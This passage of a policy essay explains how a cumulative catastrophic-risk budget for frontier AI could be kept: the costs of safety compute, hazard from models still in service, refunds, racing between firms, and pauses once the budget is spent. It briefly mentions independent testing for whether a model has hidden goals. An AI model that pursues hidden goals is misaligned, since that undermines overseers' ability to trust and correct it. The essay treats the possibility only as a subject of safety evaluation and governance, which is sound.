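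If customers give up computing power so that safety research gets a constant 14.8% of it instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If customers bear the same total loss but it is concentrated at the beginning, the chance falls to 51%. In that case, the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. Early research reduces more of the hazard still to come, and early customers lose less because there is less computing power to share and the models are weaker. No capability is delayed. The same early concentration lowers a 25% risk to 14%.

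It is less clear whether customers or capability research should give up computing power. Gan finds that taking it from customers is better if they can use more than about 64% of all computing power once development ends. But if capability research now takes more than 64%, slowing that research is better however much customers can use later. Gan cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which implies that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so it does not show whether capability research takes more than 64%.

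Neither source brings the risk close to a 5% budget at this level of sacrifice. Full-speed development has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is 27 times the 0.0513 that a 5% budget allows. The customer-funded policy roughly halves the hazard.

### Models still in use

A release keeps using up the risk budget until the developer withdraws the model, because state hazard accumulates over that time. A statistics office's privacy loss, by contrast, is fixed when it publishes a table.

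Suppose a developer has a 5% lifetime risk budget, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.0513, and has used 0.031 of it. That leaves 0.0203 for the remaining 36 months. Its current models carry a hazard of 0.0005 a month, so keeping them in service will use 0.018, and only 0.0023 is free for new releases. If the developer ignored this commitment and approved a release at 0.01, it would find the budget overspent two years later, even if it had approved nothing else.

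The developer can make room in the budget by withdrawing old models. If a new model adds 0.004 over the whole period and lets the developer retire models that would have used 0.009, the release lowers the expected total. The budget holder should therefore judge releases by their net effect, and could allow some even when the budget is nearly used up. This only works if the developer retires the old models, and customers often resist losing a model they have built products around.

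### Refunds for releases that turn out safer

Suppose the budget holder records a release's risk as 0.5%, and a year later better tests put it at 0.1%. Returning the difference to the budget is reasonable if the holder also raises old entries that turn out to be too low. Otherwise, the recorded total will understate the risk. For example, if ten releases were each recorded at 0.5%, and later evidence puts five at 0.25% and five at 0.75%, the total is still about 5%, but a holder who only lowered entries would record 3.75%.

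A safe outcome alone is a bad reason to refund a release's charge. The holder can only revise the account if no catastrophe has happened, so past releases will usually look safer than they did at the time. In the earlier case, with a 10% chance that every release carries a 10% risk and a 90% chance that none carries any, the estimate for the next release after twenty safe ones is 0.13%. If the holder rewrote all twenty earlier entries at 0.13%, the total would be 2.6%, although the series carried a risk of 8.8% at the start. Refunding the full charge after every safe release would turn the budget back into a per-release threshold.

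Evidence that could have raised or lowered the risk estimate is a better reason for a refund. One example is a new test of whether the model had hidden goals, chosen and run by someone other than the developer, because the developer will look harder for signs of safety than of danger. Those who base the budget on the claims of the people exposed might refuse even this refund, because the developer still chose to impose what it then believed was a 0.5% risk.

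### Spending before rivals do

Suppose two companies share a risk budget with 0.035 left. Each has a model that would carry a hazard of 0.03 if released now, or 0.01 after six more months of safety work. If both wait, they can release both models and use only 0.02 of the budget. If one releases immediately, only 0.005 remains, and the other cannot release its model even after the extra work. Each company therefore has a reason to go first, even though the public would then get one model at a hazard of 0.03 instead of two at a combined 0.02.

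Giving each company its own share of 0.0175 removes this race, since neither can release at 0.03 and both can release at 0.01. Putting a price on risk also helps. At $144 million per 0.01, waiting would save each company about $290 million, so a company would wait if the six-month delay cost it less than that. The delay might cost a company in a close commercial race much more.

Even with separate shares, a company will want to use its allowance quickly if it expects the holder to tighten the rules, or if it would lose any unused share at the end of a fixed period. Under a monthly cap like the AI Futures Project's, any unused allowance expires every month, so a company gains nothing by staying well below the limit. A lifetime share that a company can save for a better model gives it a reason to be careful now, provided it trusts the holder not to reduce the share later.

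### What exhaustion would require

Under Gan's formulas, a 5% budget would last about seven of the 18 months at full speed, until the industry had covered only 12% of the capability range. If development then stopped, but the companies kept their best models in use for another year and continued their usual safety research, the state hazard would add about 0.044 and bring the total risk to about 9%. Once the budget ran out, the holder would therefore need to stop releasing new models, stop training stronger ones and limit their internal use, and either withdraw the models in service or have kept enough of the budget to cover them.

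The pauses of 2026 were much narrower. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training of its most capable systems. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to particular safety problems and decided for themselves when to resume. Better safeguards can end such a pause, but they cannot restore a spent risk budget, because the risk already taken still counts against it. The next model would have to add almost no risk, or someone would have to raise the cap.

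People calling for pacing want more than these pauses, but not a full stop when the budget is exhausted. In Gan's summary, Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay argues that slower capability gains could give researchers a year or two to work on alignment, understand what happens inside models, and test them. At Gan's fitted productivity, a year of safety research with all available computing power would halve later hazard about four times, so pacing could make a budget last much longer. But a slowdown without a cap on total risk can end while the hazard is still high. According to IFP, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A budget holder would also need the capacity to slow down.

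A company that has used up its risk budget is unlikely to stop releasing models for years while its competitors continue. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that governments should make decisions about the pace of AI through democratic processes, rather than leaving them to any one lab, company or interest group. That position fits with having an outside body hold the budget, although the statement does not mention a cap on total risk.

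The AI Futures Project describes a stop that a government could impose with little preparation by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It warns that companies might generate training data in advance and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Serving customers would also keep existing models in use, so their state hazard would continue to add to the total after the budget was exhausted. The rule would therefore have to specify which models companies could still offer.

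A stop that people expect to be temporary also affects what happens afterwards. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while development is paused, so a company that resumes passes through the later levels of capability faster and spends less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This result assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, the catch-up could add more risk than the pause removed, and a holder who planned to reopen the budget would also have to limit the pace of the restart.
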